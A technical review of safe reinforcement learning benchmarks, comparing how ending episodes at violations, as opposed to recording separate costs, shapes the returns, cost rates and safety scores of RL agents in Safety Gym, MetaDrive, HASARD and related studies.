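With this simplification, Context TD3 with termination achieved the best combination of high reward and low cost on all three tasks by the end of training. On the car task, Sun and colleagues also trained an agent that kept the original budget of 50 and could observe how much of it remained. That agent had a higher cost and a lower reward than the agent with a budget of zero. The stricter problem must have been easier to learn, because it cannot have a better solution when every policy without any cost also satisfies the original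 budget.

Ending the episode at the first cost can also make a task impossible to learn. Sun and colleagues give a counterexample in which the agent starts inside a closed ring of hazard, everything worth reaching lies outside, and a budget of 1 allows one crossing. If the first cost ends the episode, the agent never sees what is beyond the ring and cannot learn to act there. The full construction, which keeps a running total of cost, still works because it allows the crossing. They doubt that such cases arise often in practice, but any task that requires a small, acceptable violation has the same structure.

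The choice of r_e also affected results on the three tasks. Lower values reduced both cost and return for plain TD3 and Context TD3, and a very low value can make an agent too conservative, according to the paper, which used −1 for these tasks. Under the proof's assumptions, r_e has no effect on the best policy once it is below the threshold, but the proof does not cover the Safety Gym tasks because they are random. If r_e acts as a penalty that the agent weighs against reward, one would expect the trade-off between cost and return to continue as r_e is lowered.

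### Learning to walk

Sun and colleagues tested loose constraints on three simulated robots (a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid) that have to move forward without falling. Standard versions of these tasks already end the episode at a fall. With the alive bonus removed during training, both plain TD3 and Context TD3 learned to move when falls ended the episode, but neither succeeded when the episode continued.

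This is good evidence that termination can help an agent learn its task, even though the best policy is the same with and without it. According to the paper, termination helps because it greatly reduces the number of states the agent has to explore. Without termination, a robot that falls early in a long episode would collect most of its data on the ground.

But the comparison changes the incentives as well as the data. Without the alive bonus, the agents whose episodes continued had no direct signal against falling, and could learn to avoid it only by finding that moving upright was faster. The agents whose episodes ended lost all their future reward at each fall. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could reset the robot after a fall but let the algorithm bootstrap, or let the episode continue and penalize the fall.

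### An independent test

*On-Policy Algorithms*, written by a different team for the OmniSafe library, reports results for early-terminated versions of PPO and TRPO, a related algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The 14 tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. Six require a simulated robot to stay under a speed limit, and eight are navigation tasks. Each agent trained for 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25.

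Unlike the agents in Sun and colleagues' own navigation experiments, these agents could incur some cost without ending the episode, which ended only when the accumulated cost reached the limit. The data-collection code of OmniSafe (2023) does not bootstrap after a termination, so reaching the limit carried the full implicit penalty.

The table gives average return and cost, in that order, for six of the tasks.

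| Task | PPO, Lagrangian | PPO, early-terminated | TRPO, Lagrangian | TRPO, early-terminated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant, speed limit | 3,262 / 12.1 | 2,802 / 0.2 | 3,042 / 19.5 | 3,053 / 0.4 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 6,624 / 5.9 | 6,321 / 0.0 | 6,551 / 59.6 | 6,332 / 0.0 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 64.7 / 28.0 | 33.0 / 24.2 | 81.2 / 22.2 | 39.2 / 23.2 |
| Car to goal, level 1 | 13.3 / 21.7 | 17.9 / 21.6 | 27.0 / 26.8 | 22.1 / 18.0 |
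| Car to button, level 1 | 0.3 / 55.5 | 4.5 / 25.0 | −0.4 / 37.5 | 4.3 / 25.0 |
| Point to goal, level 2 | 2.0 / 41.2 | 6.1 / 25.0 | 4.6 / 26.0 | 8.6 / 25.0 |

Termination did best on the ant and the humanoid. The early-terminated humanoids had no measured cost and lost less than 5 per cent of the return. On the ant, early-terminated TRPO matched the Lagrangian version's return with almost no cost. Both robots earn several units of reward per step, so they lose much more from ending an episode early than they gain from briefly breaking the speed limit. Termination did worse on the swimmer, which earned about half the Lagrangian version's return and had a cost close to the limit.

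Early-terminated PPO had a higher return than Lagrangian PPO on all eight navigation tasks, and early-terminated TRPO had a higher return than Lagrangian TRPO on six. But in 10 of these 16 early-terminated results, the average cost is exactly 25.00, the cap set by the stopping rule, so virtually every episode reached the limit. These agents did not learn to stay under the budget. Their returns also come from shortened episodes, so they are not directly comparable with the returns of Lagrangian agents, which could continue past a cost of 25.

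The early-terminated agents did learn some caution. On the first car-and-button task, plain PPO earned a reward of 17.5 at a cost of 374, or about 0.05 of reward per unit of cost. Early-terminated PPO earned 4.5 at a cost of 25, or about 0.18. On the five tasks where early-terminated PPO hit the limit every time and so never finished an episode, it still earned 1.5 to 3.8 times as much reward per unit of cost as plain PPO.

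## Safety Gym: separate costs and a cost rate over training

The tasks in that comparison belong to a line of benchmarks that began with Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released in 2019. In Safety Gym, a robot that drives into a hazard receives a cost of 1 and keeps driving, so the reward it earns after a violation is also recorded. The fast robot in the earlier example hit a hazard at step 200 and finished with a return of 200, the same as a slow robot that never hit anything. If its episode had continued at the same pace, it would have finished with at least one unsafe step and a return of 1,000, compared with the slow robot's 200.

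### Separate functions for task and safety

Each Safety Gym environment puts a robot in an arena with obstacles. The robot is a simple point that turns and drives, a car with two driven wheels, or a four-legged machine called Doggo. It has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a goal. The obstacles include fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and hazards, which are circles on the ground that a robot can cross without any physical effect. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot memorize a safe route.

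The reward depends only on the task. In the goal task, for example, the robot earns reward for moving closer to the goal and a bonus for reaching it. A separate function returns a cost of 1 for any step with an unsafe contact and 0 for every other step. An algorithm that ignores the cost therefore trains on the task alone.

Reaching a goal does not end an episode either, because a new goal then appears. By default, the software stops an episode before its time limit only for technical reasons, such as finding no room for the new goal. In the published experiments, every episode lasted 1,000 steps. Ray and colleagues give no reason for this length and do not argue for or against ending an episode at a violation.

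The Safety Gym paper criticizes methods that judge safety only by the return from a single fixed reward function, because they "inappropriately conflate task performance specifications and safety specifications". It adds that even a fixed penalty that makes the final policy safe does not guarantee safety during training.

OpenAI's announcement of the *Safety Gym* benchmark (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If a trip earns 10, a collision costs 5, and reckless driving adds one of each per day, the car gains 5 a day by driving recklessly. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car stays within that rate.

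Termination without a separate cost gives the designer no direct way to choose a collision rate, although Ray and colleagues do not say so. The implicit penalty for a collision, here the lost pay for all the car's remaining trips, might well still deter the reckless driver.

Ray and colleagues also expect separate safety rules to transfer better between tasks. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for teaching a robot to assemble another, but a cost for striking a human applies to both. They acknowledge the criticism that a designer can get a cost function wrong just as easily as a reward function, and reply that agents could learn costs from human data too. Their own suite has an example of the problem. The easier goal environments with hazards also contain a vase, but hitting it incurs no cost, so a policy can hit the vase and still have zero cost.

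### Testing the task without the hazards

Safety Gym combines three robots, three tasks and three levels of difficulty into 27 environments. The nine at level 0 contain no hazards or other unsafe objects, so they test the task alone. The 18 at levels 1 and 2 add unsafe objects, with many more at level 2. A robot that cannot reach its goals at level 0 has a problem with the task. If the same algorithm succeeds at level 0 but fails at level 1, the cause is the unsafe objects or the attempt to avoid them.

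The published results cover the 18 environments with hazards. Ray and colleagues trained plain PPO and TRPO agents in these environments without cost information, to check that good performance at the task does not automatically produce safe behaviour. They compared these agents with constrained ones that had a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode. The table gives averages at the end of training, relative to plain PPO.

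| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The violation score counts only cost above the budget. In an environment where plain PPO has a cost of 125, which is 100 over the budget, a score of 0.593 corresponds to a cost of 84.3 and a score of 0.026 to a cost of 27.6. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that exceeds the budget below every agent that meets it, regardless of reward. CPO does badly under this rule despite its high return.

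These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They come from hand-tuned settings and three training runs per environment. CPO's poor result also contradicted the 2017 paper, led by Achiam, that introduced the method. But the figures show that reward and safety conflict in these environments, since the agents with the highest returns also had the highest costs.

Separate reward and cost scores help a designer see why training failed on the Doggo robot. Plain PPO learned to walk and earned high returns, so the robot was capable of the task. TRPO with a multiplier could handle costs, since on the point robot it almost met the budget and kept 57 per cent of plain PPO's return. On Doggo, the same method kept 5 per cent of the return, and PPO with a multiplier kept none. Both had low violation scores because the agents had failed to learn to walk safely and barely moved, so they seldom hit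 anything. From a single low return, a designer could not have distinguished this failure from a robot that walked well but ended each episode in a hazard.

### Rewards that favour safe or unsafe behaviour

Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, built a benchmark around whether the highest-reward policy is safe. They call an environment reward-aligned if that policy is safe and reward-misaligned otherwise. This closely matches Sun and colleagues' distinction between loose and tight constraints.

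One of Hunt and colleagues' tasks resembles the Safety Gym goal task, except that hitting an obstacle ends the episode. In another, pointmesses, a robot earns reward for clearing up messes. When it hits an obstacle, the obstacle disappears and a random number of new messes take its place, so the robot can earn more reward by crashing on purpose and cleaning up. They consider this incorrect behaviour and use the task to test for it. If a crash ended the episode, the robot could not collect the extra reward, and the task would no longer reveal whether an agent exploits the loophole.

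The experiment compared plain PPO with PPO plus a safety filter, which replaces any unsafe action with a randomly chosen safe one. The table gives the final reward and the total number of unsafe actions during training for three of the four tasks.

| Task | PPO, reward | PPO, unsafe actions | With filter, reward | With filter, unsafe actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cruise control | 529 | 13,983 | 967 | 0 |
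| Goal-finding | 0.233 | 3,733 | 0.228 | 0 |
| Pointmesses | −0.25 | 3,819 | −0.225 | 0 |

In the cruise-control task, a car has to follow another at a set distance. PPO earned a reward of 529 without the filter and 967 with it. The learning algorithm was the same in both conditions, so the filter must account for the difference. Plain PPO's low reward was at least partly a safety problem, which would not have been clear from the reward alone.

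The pointmesses result is less informative. Plain PPO earned no more than the filtered agent, so there is no sign that it learned to gain reward by crashing. According to the paper, both the goal-finding and pointmesses tasks are hard because hitting an obstacle ends the episode, but this contradicts its description of pointmesses. The two tasks differ in their rewards as well as in what happens after a crash, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of termination.

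### The cost rate

Ray and colleagues wanted to measure safety throughout training as well as at the end. Their measure is the cost rate:

ρ = total cost during training / total number of steps

The Safety Gym paper uses the cost rate ρ, the average cost per step over all of training, rather than a measure that counts only cost above the budget, because every unsafe step carries risk. The cost rate also allows comparisons between training runs of different lengths. With episodes of T steps and a budget of d, the average training episode meets the budget if ρT ≤ d. For a budget of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the cost rate must be at most 0.025.

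Ray and colleagues concede that a much longer run can "average away" early harm. Suppose 10 per cent of an agent's steps are unsafe during its first million steps and 0.5 per cent afterwards. After 10 million steps it has taken 145,000 unsafe steps, a rate of 0.0145. After 20 million it has taken 195,000, but the rate has fallen to about 0.0098. Ray and colleagues also note that a run whose costs swing widely can have the same rate as a steady one, although the steady one is preferable.

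When every episode has the same length, the cost rate is the average cost per episode divided by that length. Termination makes episode lengths vary, so this no longer holds. One violation in a 50-step episode and twenty in a 1,000-step episode both give a rate of 0.02, but the average cost per episode is 1 for the first agent and 20 for the second. With a budget of 10 per episode, the first agent would be within the limit and the second would exceed it.

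Termination can also change the cost rate of a policy whose behaviour stays the same. Suppose a robot repeatedly drives safely for 200 steps and then spends 30 steps in a hazard. If its episodes continue through violations, its cost rate is 30/230, or about 0.13. If each violation ends the episode, the rate is 1/201, or about 0.005, because the episode ends before the other 29 unsafe steps.

The distortion can also go the other way. Suppose the only hazard is near the start, and a robot touches it for one step, at step 50. In a full episode of 1,000 steps, the cost rate is 0.001. If contact ends the episode, the robot returns to the start and touches the hazard again 50 steps later, so the rate rises to 0.02. A benchmark that ends episodes at violations could therefore report a higher or lower cost rate than one that does not, even if the robots drove identically.

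### Violations that should happen only once

Letting the robot continue also has a drawback, because it treats every violation as repeatable. Ray and colleagues introduce their benchmark with examples such as robots that must never injure the people around them, yet their experiments allow 25 unsafe steps per episode. That budget would be absurd if each unsafe step were a collision with a person. Hazards also do no damage to the simulated robot. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a later benchmark built on Safety Gym, criticizes Safety Gym's contact physics as too simple, because objects do not bounce off each other realistically. The reward that a robot earns after a violation may therefore overstate what a real robot could still achieve.

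Part of this objection concerns the budget, which Ray and colleagues let the designer choose in Safety Gym. The designer can set it to zero and still let the episode continue after a violation. Any violation then makes the policy inadmissible, but the simulator still records how much more harm the policy does.

The rest concerns severity. A cost of 1 per unsafe step cannot distinguish 20 brief contacts from one contact that lasts 20 steps. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure that does. For each episode, they divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the length of the episode. They take the highest of these values in each batch of training episodes, and then average over batches:

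EMCC = average over batches of max(longest unsafe run / episode length)

The name is short for "expected maximum consecutive cost steps". Eckel and colleagues calculate this measure separately for each third of training, so that danger early in training is visible even if the final policy is safe. They can also restrict the average to the worst batches.

Eckel and colleagues illustrate the idea with two paths of similar total cost through a simple two-dimensional world. The longest unsafe run is 8 steps on one path and 3 on the other, so if both episodes last 50 steps, the scores are 0.16 and 0.06. They consider a long unsafe run more harmful than occasional contacts. They also think it is less useful for learning, because an agent that crosses the boundary often but briefly collects more information about where the boundary is.

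This measure depends on episodes continuing after a violation. If the first violation ended the episode, the longest unsafe run would always be one step. A contact at step 50 would score 0.02, and an identical contact at step 1,000 would score 0.001. The earliest violation in each batch would determine the result.

It also equates severity with duration. A fatal collision and a light brush get the same score if each lasts one step. Distinguishing them requires giving the collision a larger cost, which Safety Gym's software allows but its standard environments do not do.

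In the same two-dimensional world, Eckel and colleagues varied what happens when an agent tries to enter the forbidden region. At the easiest level, the environment undoes the move and adds a cost of 1. At the next level, the agent can enter the same region. Two of the five algorithms had runs that found the best safe area at the easiest level, but only one reached it within the budget at the next level. The response to a violation therefore affected which methods appeared to work, even though no violation ended an episode.

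### Counting only the safe episodes

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, take the catastrophe objection further. They argue that no catastrophic failure is acceptable, and that a positive budget confuses the problem statement with a setting the designer tunes to make learning work. Their algorithm aims for zero cost. Each update must achieve a fixed share of the largest cost reduction available, which leaves some room to improve the reward. They focus on the finished policy's safety and assume that training happens where violations do no real harm.

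They tested it on Safety-Gymnasium, the 2023 successor to Safety Gym, whose navigation tasks also let the robot continue after a violation. In addition to ordinary returns and costs, Wagner and colleagues report two scores. If episode i has return Rᵢ and total cost Cᵢ, and there are N episodes, then

- safety probability = (number of episodes with Cᵢ = 0) / N
- safe reward = (sum of Rᵢ over episodes with Cᵢ = 0) / N

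The safe reward divides by all N episodes, so an episode with any violation counts as zero. The episode loses its whole return whether the violation comes early or late, whereas the implicit penalty shrinks towards the end of the episode.

The safe reward alone still mixes safety with skill. A policy that earns 1,000 in every episode but commits a violation in half of them has a safe reward of 500, the same as a policy that earns 500 every time and never commits one. The safety probability distinguishes them because it is 50 per cent for the first and 100 per cent for the second. The table gives the scores for a difficult task in which the point robot has to reach goals. CUP is another constrained method, and all the methods except SB-TRPO had a budget of zero.

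| Method | Safety probability | Safe reward | Return | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SB-TRPO | 0.68 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier | 0.47 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 42 |
| CPO | 0.86 | −1.3 | −1.5 | 9.3 |
| CUP | 0.15 | 0.95 | 7.2 | 110 |

CUP was by far the best at reaching goals, but 85 per cent of its episodes contained a violation. SB-TRPO's average cost of 18 would satisfy the usual budget of 25, yet about a third of its episodes were unsafe, and those had an average cost of about 56.

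CPO's scores show a flaw in the safe reward. CPO's average return was negative, so counting its unsafe episodes as zero raised its score from −1.5 to −1.3. Ending episodes on violations distorts training in the same way when rewards are negative, but the safe reward affects only the evaluation.

Wagner and colleagues also gave several of the older methods a budget of 15. On a task in which a swimming robot has to stay under a speed limit, CPO's safety probability then fell from 0.99 to 0.001. A policy can thus keep to a modest average cost while committing a violation in almost every episode. On a task in which a car drives in circles, the larger budget lowered CPO's safety probability from 0.99 to 0.54 but raised its safe reward from 0.96 to 8.3. The paper's conclusion that the larger budget reduced safety on its easier tasks without substantially improving reward is therefore too sweeping.

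### When a walking robot falls

Safety-Gymnasium returns the cost as a separate value at every step and distinguishes termination from truncation, whereas Safety Gym has a single flag for the end of an episode. The distinction matters most for the speed-limit tasks, which adapt standard walking robots. These tasks probably keep the standard rule that a fall ends the episode. If so, a fall carries the full implicit penalty, while speeding adds a cost and lets the episode continue.

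A fall would then also improve the robot's safety record, because the robot cannot break the speed limit after the episode ends. A robot with a 0.1 per cent chance of speeding at each step completes 1,000 steps without speeding in about 37 per cent of episodes. If it always falls after 50 steps, it avoids speeding in about 95 per cent of episodes.

One of Wagner and colleagues' results fits this pattern. On the hopper task, C-TRPO, a relative of CPO, had a perfect safety probability but a safe reward of only 4.2, compared with 860 for SB-TRPO. The standard hopper task gives an alive bonus of 1 per step, so C-TRPO's hopper probably fell almost at once.

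## MetaDrive: a driving simulator that stops ending episodes at a crash

MetaDrive, the driving simulator that Li, Peng and colleagues introduced in *MetaDrive* (2021), assembles maps from blocks such as curves, roundabouts and intersections, adds traffic, and has an agent drive a car to a destination. Its rule for crashes depends on the task. In generalization tasks, which test driving on unfamiliar roads, a crash ends the episode with a reward of −5. In safe-exploration tasks, which scatter traffic cones and broken-down vehicles on the road, the car drives on after a crash and the simulator records a cost of 1. Li and colleagues write that "the learning agent is required to balance the reward and the cost".

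### One crash under both rules

The reward for each step is

R = R_disp + 0.1 × R_speed + R_term

- R_disp is the distance the car moves along its lane during the step, in metres.
- R_speed is the car's speed divided by a maximum of 80 km/h.
- R_term applies only on the last step of an episode, where it replaces the other two terms. It is +10 if the car has arrived and −5 if it has crashed or broken a traffic rule, for example by leaving the road.

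The speed term adds the same total reward over a given distance at any speed, because a car going twice as fast earns twice as much per step for half as many steps. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, the total is about 0.045 per metre. Driving faster still increases the return, but only because of discounting and the time limit.

Suppose the car crashes with 200 metres left. Finishing the route would bring 200 for progress, 9 for speed and 10 for arriving, or 219 in total. If the crash ends the episode, the car loses that 219 and receives −5, a total loss of 224. The stated penalty is about 2 per cent of this loss, and the rest is the implicit penalty. The total loss would be 36 with 20 metres left and 851 with 800 metres left.

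Discounting narrows the range. At MetaDrive's discount factor of 0.99 and a speed of 40 km/h, the discounted reward for the rest of the drive is about 28 with 20 metres left, 99 with 200 metres left and 116 with 800 metres left. Even the smallest figure is more than five times the stated penalty.

If the car drives on, the crash adds a cost of 1 for each step of contact, however far the car is from its destination. The −5 does not apply, because the episode has not ended. The car can still earn the 219, though it may lose time or get stuck.

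The weight on the cost in training determines how strongly a cost of 1 deters the agent. At a weight of 1, a crash cancels out one metre of progress. The weight would have to be 224 to match the undiscounted loss from ending the episode with 200 metres left.

### The safe-exploration experiment

Li and colleagues trained five kinds of agent for 500,000 steps each, with five random seeds. Four used either PPO or SAC, an algorithm that reuses stored experience. Each algorithm had one version that subtracts the cost from the reward, which they call reward shaping, and one that uses a Lagrangian multiplier. The fifth used CPO. The constrained methods had a cost limit of 1 per episode. The table gives results on test maps, where success means reaching the destination, and its last column divides average cost by average return.

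| Method | Return | Cost | Success rate | Cost per 100 of return |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SAC, reward shaping | 327 | 3.38 | 80% | 1.0 |
| PPO, reward shaping | 197 | 3.33 | 21% | 1.7 |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 324 | 1.90 | 71% | 0.6 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 270 | 1.82 | 48% | 0.7 |
| CPO | 194 | 1.71 | 21% | 0.9 |

The Lagrangian version of SAC had a 44 per cent lower cost than the reward-shaping version and only 1 per cent less return, but it reached the destination less often. The reward-shaping versions of SAC and PPO had almost the same cost, but PPO's car made much less progress, so it had more collisions relative to how far it got.

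None of the five methods met the cost limit of 1 on the test maps. Overfitting may be part of the reason. In a separate experiment, PPO agents trained on only a few maps had high costs on new ones even when their training costs were low. An agent that only imitated human driving met the limit, with a cost of 1.00, but it reached the destination in 1 per cent of episodes.

As with Safety Gym's Doggo robot, a low cost can reflect a lack of movement. The link between movement and cost may also explain why the cost of SAC with reward shaping peaked during training just as the agent was learning fastest. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, found an extreme case in a racing task from Safety-Gymnasium, where no agent completed any of the route's seven stages in 1,000 test episodes. Across six groups of agents, average cost had a correlation of 0.98 with distance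 travelled, so the agents with the lowest costs were mostly those that had moved least.

In safe exploration, a car can hit several cones and still count as a success. The success rates in the table therefore also mean something different from those in the generalization tasks, where a crash ends the episode and so every successful drive is free of crashes.

### When leaving the road ends the episode

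Later studies have used MetaDrive with different rules, especially for cars that leave the road. In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could improve a trained agent's driving by activating units in its neural network. They kept the original reward formula and let the car continue after hitting a vehicle or an obstacle, but ended the episode if the car left the drivable area.

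Leaving the road with 200 metres left therefore loses 224 in reward, while a brief collision adds a cost of 1. If a broken-down car blocks the lane and the agent can only get around it by driving over the verge, it does better by hitting the car unless the weight on the cost is very high.

Without human help, the PPO agents in this study had a return of 235, a cost of 3.37 and a success rate of 75 per cent. The Lagrangian PPO agents in the original experiment had a higher return, 270, but a lower success rate, 48 per cent. Return depends on route length as well as driving skill, so the original MetaDrive paper treats success rate as the better measure for comparing agents across many maps.

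### Sending the car back to the start

In *Safe CoR*, Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2024) used episodes of 1,000 steps. When the car left the road, they moved it back to the start and kept counting steps. They wrote their own reward for speed and passing waypoints, and added a cost of 1 for collisions and leaving the road.

If the simulator moves the car back to the start after a violation without ending the episode, and the algorithm treats the move as an ordinary step, the learning target is r + γV(start), where V(start) is the value of the starting position. The car loses only the difference between the value of carrying on and the value of starting again, which can be negative. Under MetaDrive's original reward, the discounted future reward is about 99 for a car with 200 metres left and about 116 for a car at the start of a long route. Leaving the road would then gain the car about 17, because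 it could earn reward for the same stretch of road again.

The separate cost can outweigh this incentive and may have done so in these experiments, where CPO left the road only 0.12 times per episode. SAC, which had no cost constraint, left the road about seven times per episode and never reached the destination. It was also the only trained agent with no crashes, probably because it kept returning to the start before it met much traffic.

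### Letting the car continue off the road

Tetteh and Fleming did not end episodes for collisions or for leaving the road. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the cost budget was 25. They compared a Lagrangian version of PPO with a version that added a reward bonus from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description such as safe driving. The test returns in the table exclude this bonus. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

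| Difficulty | Method | Cost | Return | Return + 5 × cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | PPO, Lagrangian | 81.0 | −307 | 98 |
| Easy | With CLIP bonus | 194.7 | −845 | 129 |
| Medium | PPO, Lagrangian | 176.4 | −794 | 88 |
| Medium | With CLIP bonus | 129.9 | −543 | 107 |
| Hard | PPO, Lagrangian | 149.8 | −653 | 96 |
| Hard | With CLIP bonus | 105.1 | −468 | 58 |

Some of these cars must have spent much of the episode in violation. On the hard maps, 31.6 per cent of the Lagrangian agent's episodes had a cost above 100. Given the overall average, the cost of those episodes must have averaged at least 400.

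The returns are also strongly negative, although the original reward is given for progress. Across training runs, return and cost had a correlation of −0.995. This doesn't support Tetteh and Fleming's inference that lower costs may reflect less movement, because cars that moved less would usually have both lower returns and lower costs, which would make the correlation positive. Their better evidence is that, on the hard maps, 28.6 per cent of episodes with the CLIP bonus had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2 per cent without it.

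A likelier reason for the correlation is that the simulator kept applying the penalty of −5 on every unsafe step. The average return falls by about 4.7 for each extra unit of cost, and adding back 5 per unit makes all six returns positive. This explanation is not in the paper, but if it is right, removing termination did not separate the reward and safety signals, because a penalty that the designers intended to apply once, at the end of an episode, would have dominated the return.

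The test procedure may matter too. In an earlier version of the study, *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), the CLIP agent cut the share of medium-difficulty episodes with a cost above 100 from 41 to 26 per cent. In the later version, the share was 28 per cent with CLIP and 26 per cent without it. For that version, Tetteh and Fleming held the traffic fixed during testing and started a new simulator for every episode, but they also trained new agents, so the cause of the change is unclear.

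### The same driving, scored three ways

Suppose a car drives safely at 40 km/h for 300 steps and then leaves the road. The episode limit is 1,000 steps, the route is too long to finish, and each step off the road has a cost of 1. The table compares the three rules for leaving the road, using MetaDrive's original reward formula.

| After the car leaves the road | Study with this rule | Cost | Return |
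|---|---|---:|---:|
| The episode ends | Li and colleagues, shared control | 1 | 343 |
| The car returns to the start and repeats the drive | Kwon and colleagues | 3 | about 1,160 |
| The car stays off the road until the time limit | Tetteh and Fleming | 700 | 348 |

If the simulator also subtracts 5 on every step off the road, the last return becomes about −3,150. The same driving would be well within a budget of 25 under the first two rules and far over it under the third. The car that leaves the road three times gets the highest return.

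Published results differ just as widely. In the original MetaDrive experiment, CPO had a return of 194, a success rate of 21 per cent and an average cost of 1.7. In the experiments by Kwon and colleagues, it had a return of 854, a success rate of 94 per cent and an average of 16 violations per episode. The reward, the speed limit and the treatment of cars that left the road had all changed, so these figures do not show that CPO became better at driving but less safe.

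The safety measures also differ. Kwon and colleagues report violations, but their overall score subtracts 5 for each unit of cost. The gap between CPO's reward and its score implies an average cost of about 34, roughly twice its number of violations. A reader who mistook the violation count for the cost would wrongly conclude that CPO had met a budget of 25.

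## HASARD: the same games with and without hard constraints

The MetaDrive studies applied different rules to the same violation, but they also changed the reward or the training, so their results are hard to compare. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy tried both kinds of rule within one benchmark, *HASARD*. It has six tasks based on the first-person shooter Doom, in which the agent sees only what a player would see on the screen. Each task has three levels of difficulty and two safety settings. In the soft setting, the agent has a cost budget for each episode, and a violation adds to this separate cost without ending the game. In the hard setting, the budget is zero, and a violation either ends the episode or destroys some of the agent's progress.

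| Task | What the agent should do | What it should avoid | Soft budget |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Armament Burden | Deliver weapons | Carrying too much | 50 |
| Volcanic Venture | Collect items | Walking on lava | 50 |
| Remedy Rush | Collect health vials | Picking up decoys | 5 |
| Collateral Damage | Eliminate enemies | Killing neutral characters | 5 |
| Precipice Plunge | Descend a cave | Damage from falls | 50 |
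| Detonator's Dilemma | Blow up barrels | Harming neutral characters | 5 |

### Lava and falls

In Volcanic Venture, the agent earns reward for collecting items scattered over a landscape of lava and safe ground. In the soft setting, it can take a shortcut across the lava, incur the cost and keep collecting. Plain PPO ignores the cost, and the HASARD project page describes it running in circles without regard to the lava. Under the hard setting's general rule, the first step onto lava ends the episode.

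In Precipice Plunge, the agent starts high in a cave and must reach the bottom. It can drop long distances and take damage, or follow a winding path down. The soft setting records the damage as a cost and lets the agent continue. Under the hard setting's general rule, the first damaging fall ends the episode.

The two tasks differ in how much reward an agent must give up to be safe. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reprints the benchmark's soft-setting scores next to those of its own method. At Level 1 of Volcanic Venture, plain PPO earned a reward of 51.6 with a cost of 173. Lagrangian PPO cut the cost to 52, roughly the budget, but earned 42.4, or 18 per cent less reward. At Level 1 of Precipice Plunge, plain PPO earned 243 with a cost of 476, while PPO with the cost subtracted from its reward earned 238 with a cost of 0.7. The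 agent can therefore avoid nearly all damage there and give up only about 2 per cent of the reward. In the terms of Sun and colleagues, the constraint is tight in Volcanic Venture and almost loose in Precipice Plunge, at least at Level 1.

### Soft and hard scores

The table compares Lagrangian PPO in the two settings at Level 1.

| Task | Soft budget | Soft cost | Soft reward | Hard reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
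| Volcanic Venture | 50 | 52.00 | 42.40 | 1.15 |
| Remedy Rush | 5 | 5.25 | 36.37 | 0.01 |
| Collateral Damage | 5 | 5.61 | 29.09 | 0.15 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 5 | 5.62 | 21.49 | 0.03 |
| Precipice Plunge | 50 | 44.96 | 147.24 | 194.4 |

In the soft setting, the agent stayed close to its budget in every task and earned a reasonable reward. In the hard setting, its reward was at least 97 per cent lower in four tasks and 32 per cent higher in Precipice Plunge.

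The gain in Precipice Plunge fits a constraint that rules out little reward. A harsh response to falls steers the agent towards the winding path, which leads to nearly all the reward. A budget of 50 also allows every descent that a budget of zero allows, so if the two settings reward a safe descent equally, the lower soft score must come from what the agent learned, not from a limit on what it could earn. At Level 3, the hard setting might well have the opposite effect, since plain PPO earned 487 there but PPO with the cost subtracted earned only 15.

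The losses in the other tasks could have a trivial explanation. If an agent behaved just as before but its episodes ended at the first violation, its score would fall because it had less time to play. Suppose that each violation in Remedy Rush costs 1 and that violations and rewards both come at random, at a steady rate. With an average of n violations in a full episode, the share of the episode that comes before the first one is, on average,

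(1 − e⁻ⁿ) / n

For n = 5.25 the share is 19 per cent, so the soft agent would earn about 6.9 in shortened episodes, while the hard agent earned 0.01. The same calculation gives about 5.2 in Collateral Damage and 3.8 in Detonator's Dilemma, where the hard agents earned 0.15 and 0.03. So shorter episodes alone do not explain the collapse in these three tasks.

They might in Volcanic Venture, where the estimate is 0.8 if each unit of cost is a separate visit to the lava and about 8 if the agent makes five long visits. The actual score, 1.15, is between the two.

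### Why an agent might stop trying

The hard setting cuts the budget to zero, raises costs and withholds rewards all at once, and a violation does not end the episode in every task. *HASARD* does not specify whether a violation ends the episode or destroys progress in Remedy Rush, Collateral Damage and Detonator's Dilemma, the three tasks with the lowest hard scores. Withheld rewards could also lower a score even if the agent's behaviour did not change.

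Even if a violation does end the episode in those tasks, the implicit penalty probably isn't what keeps the reward so low. An agent that earns 0.01 per episode has almost no future reward to lose. If rewards are never negative, an agent that reaches for a vial and gets a decoy earns at worst nothing, the same as if it had stood still. Termination can still slow learning by cutting off data.

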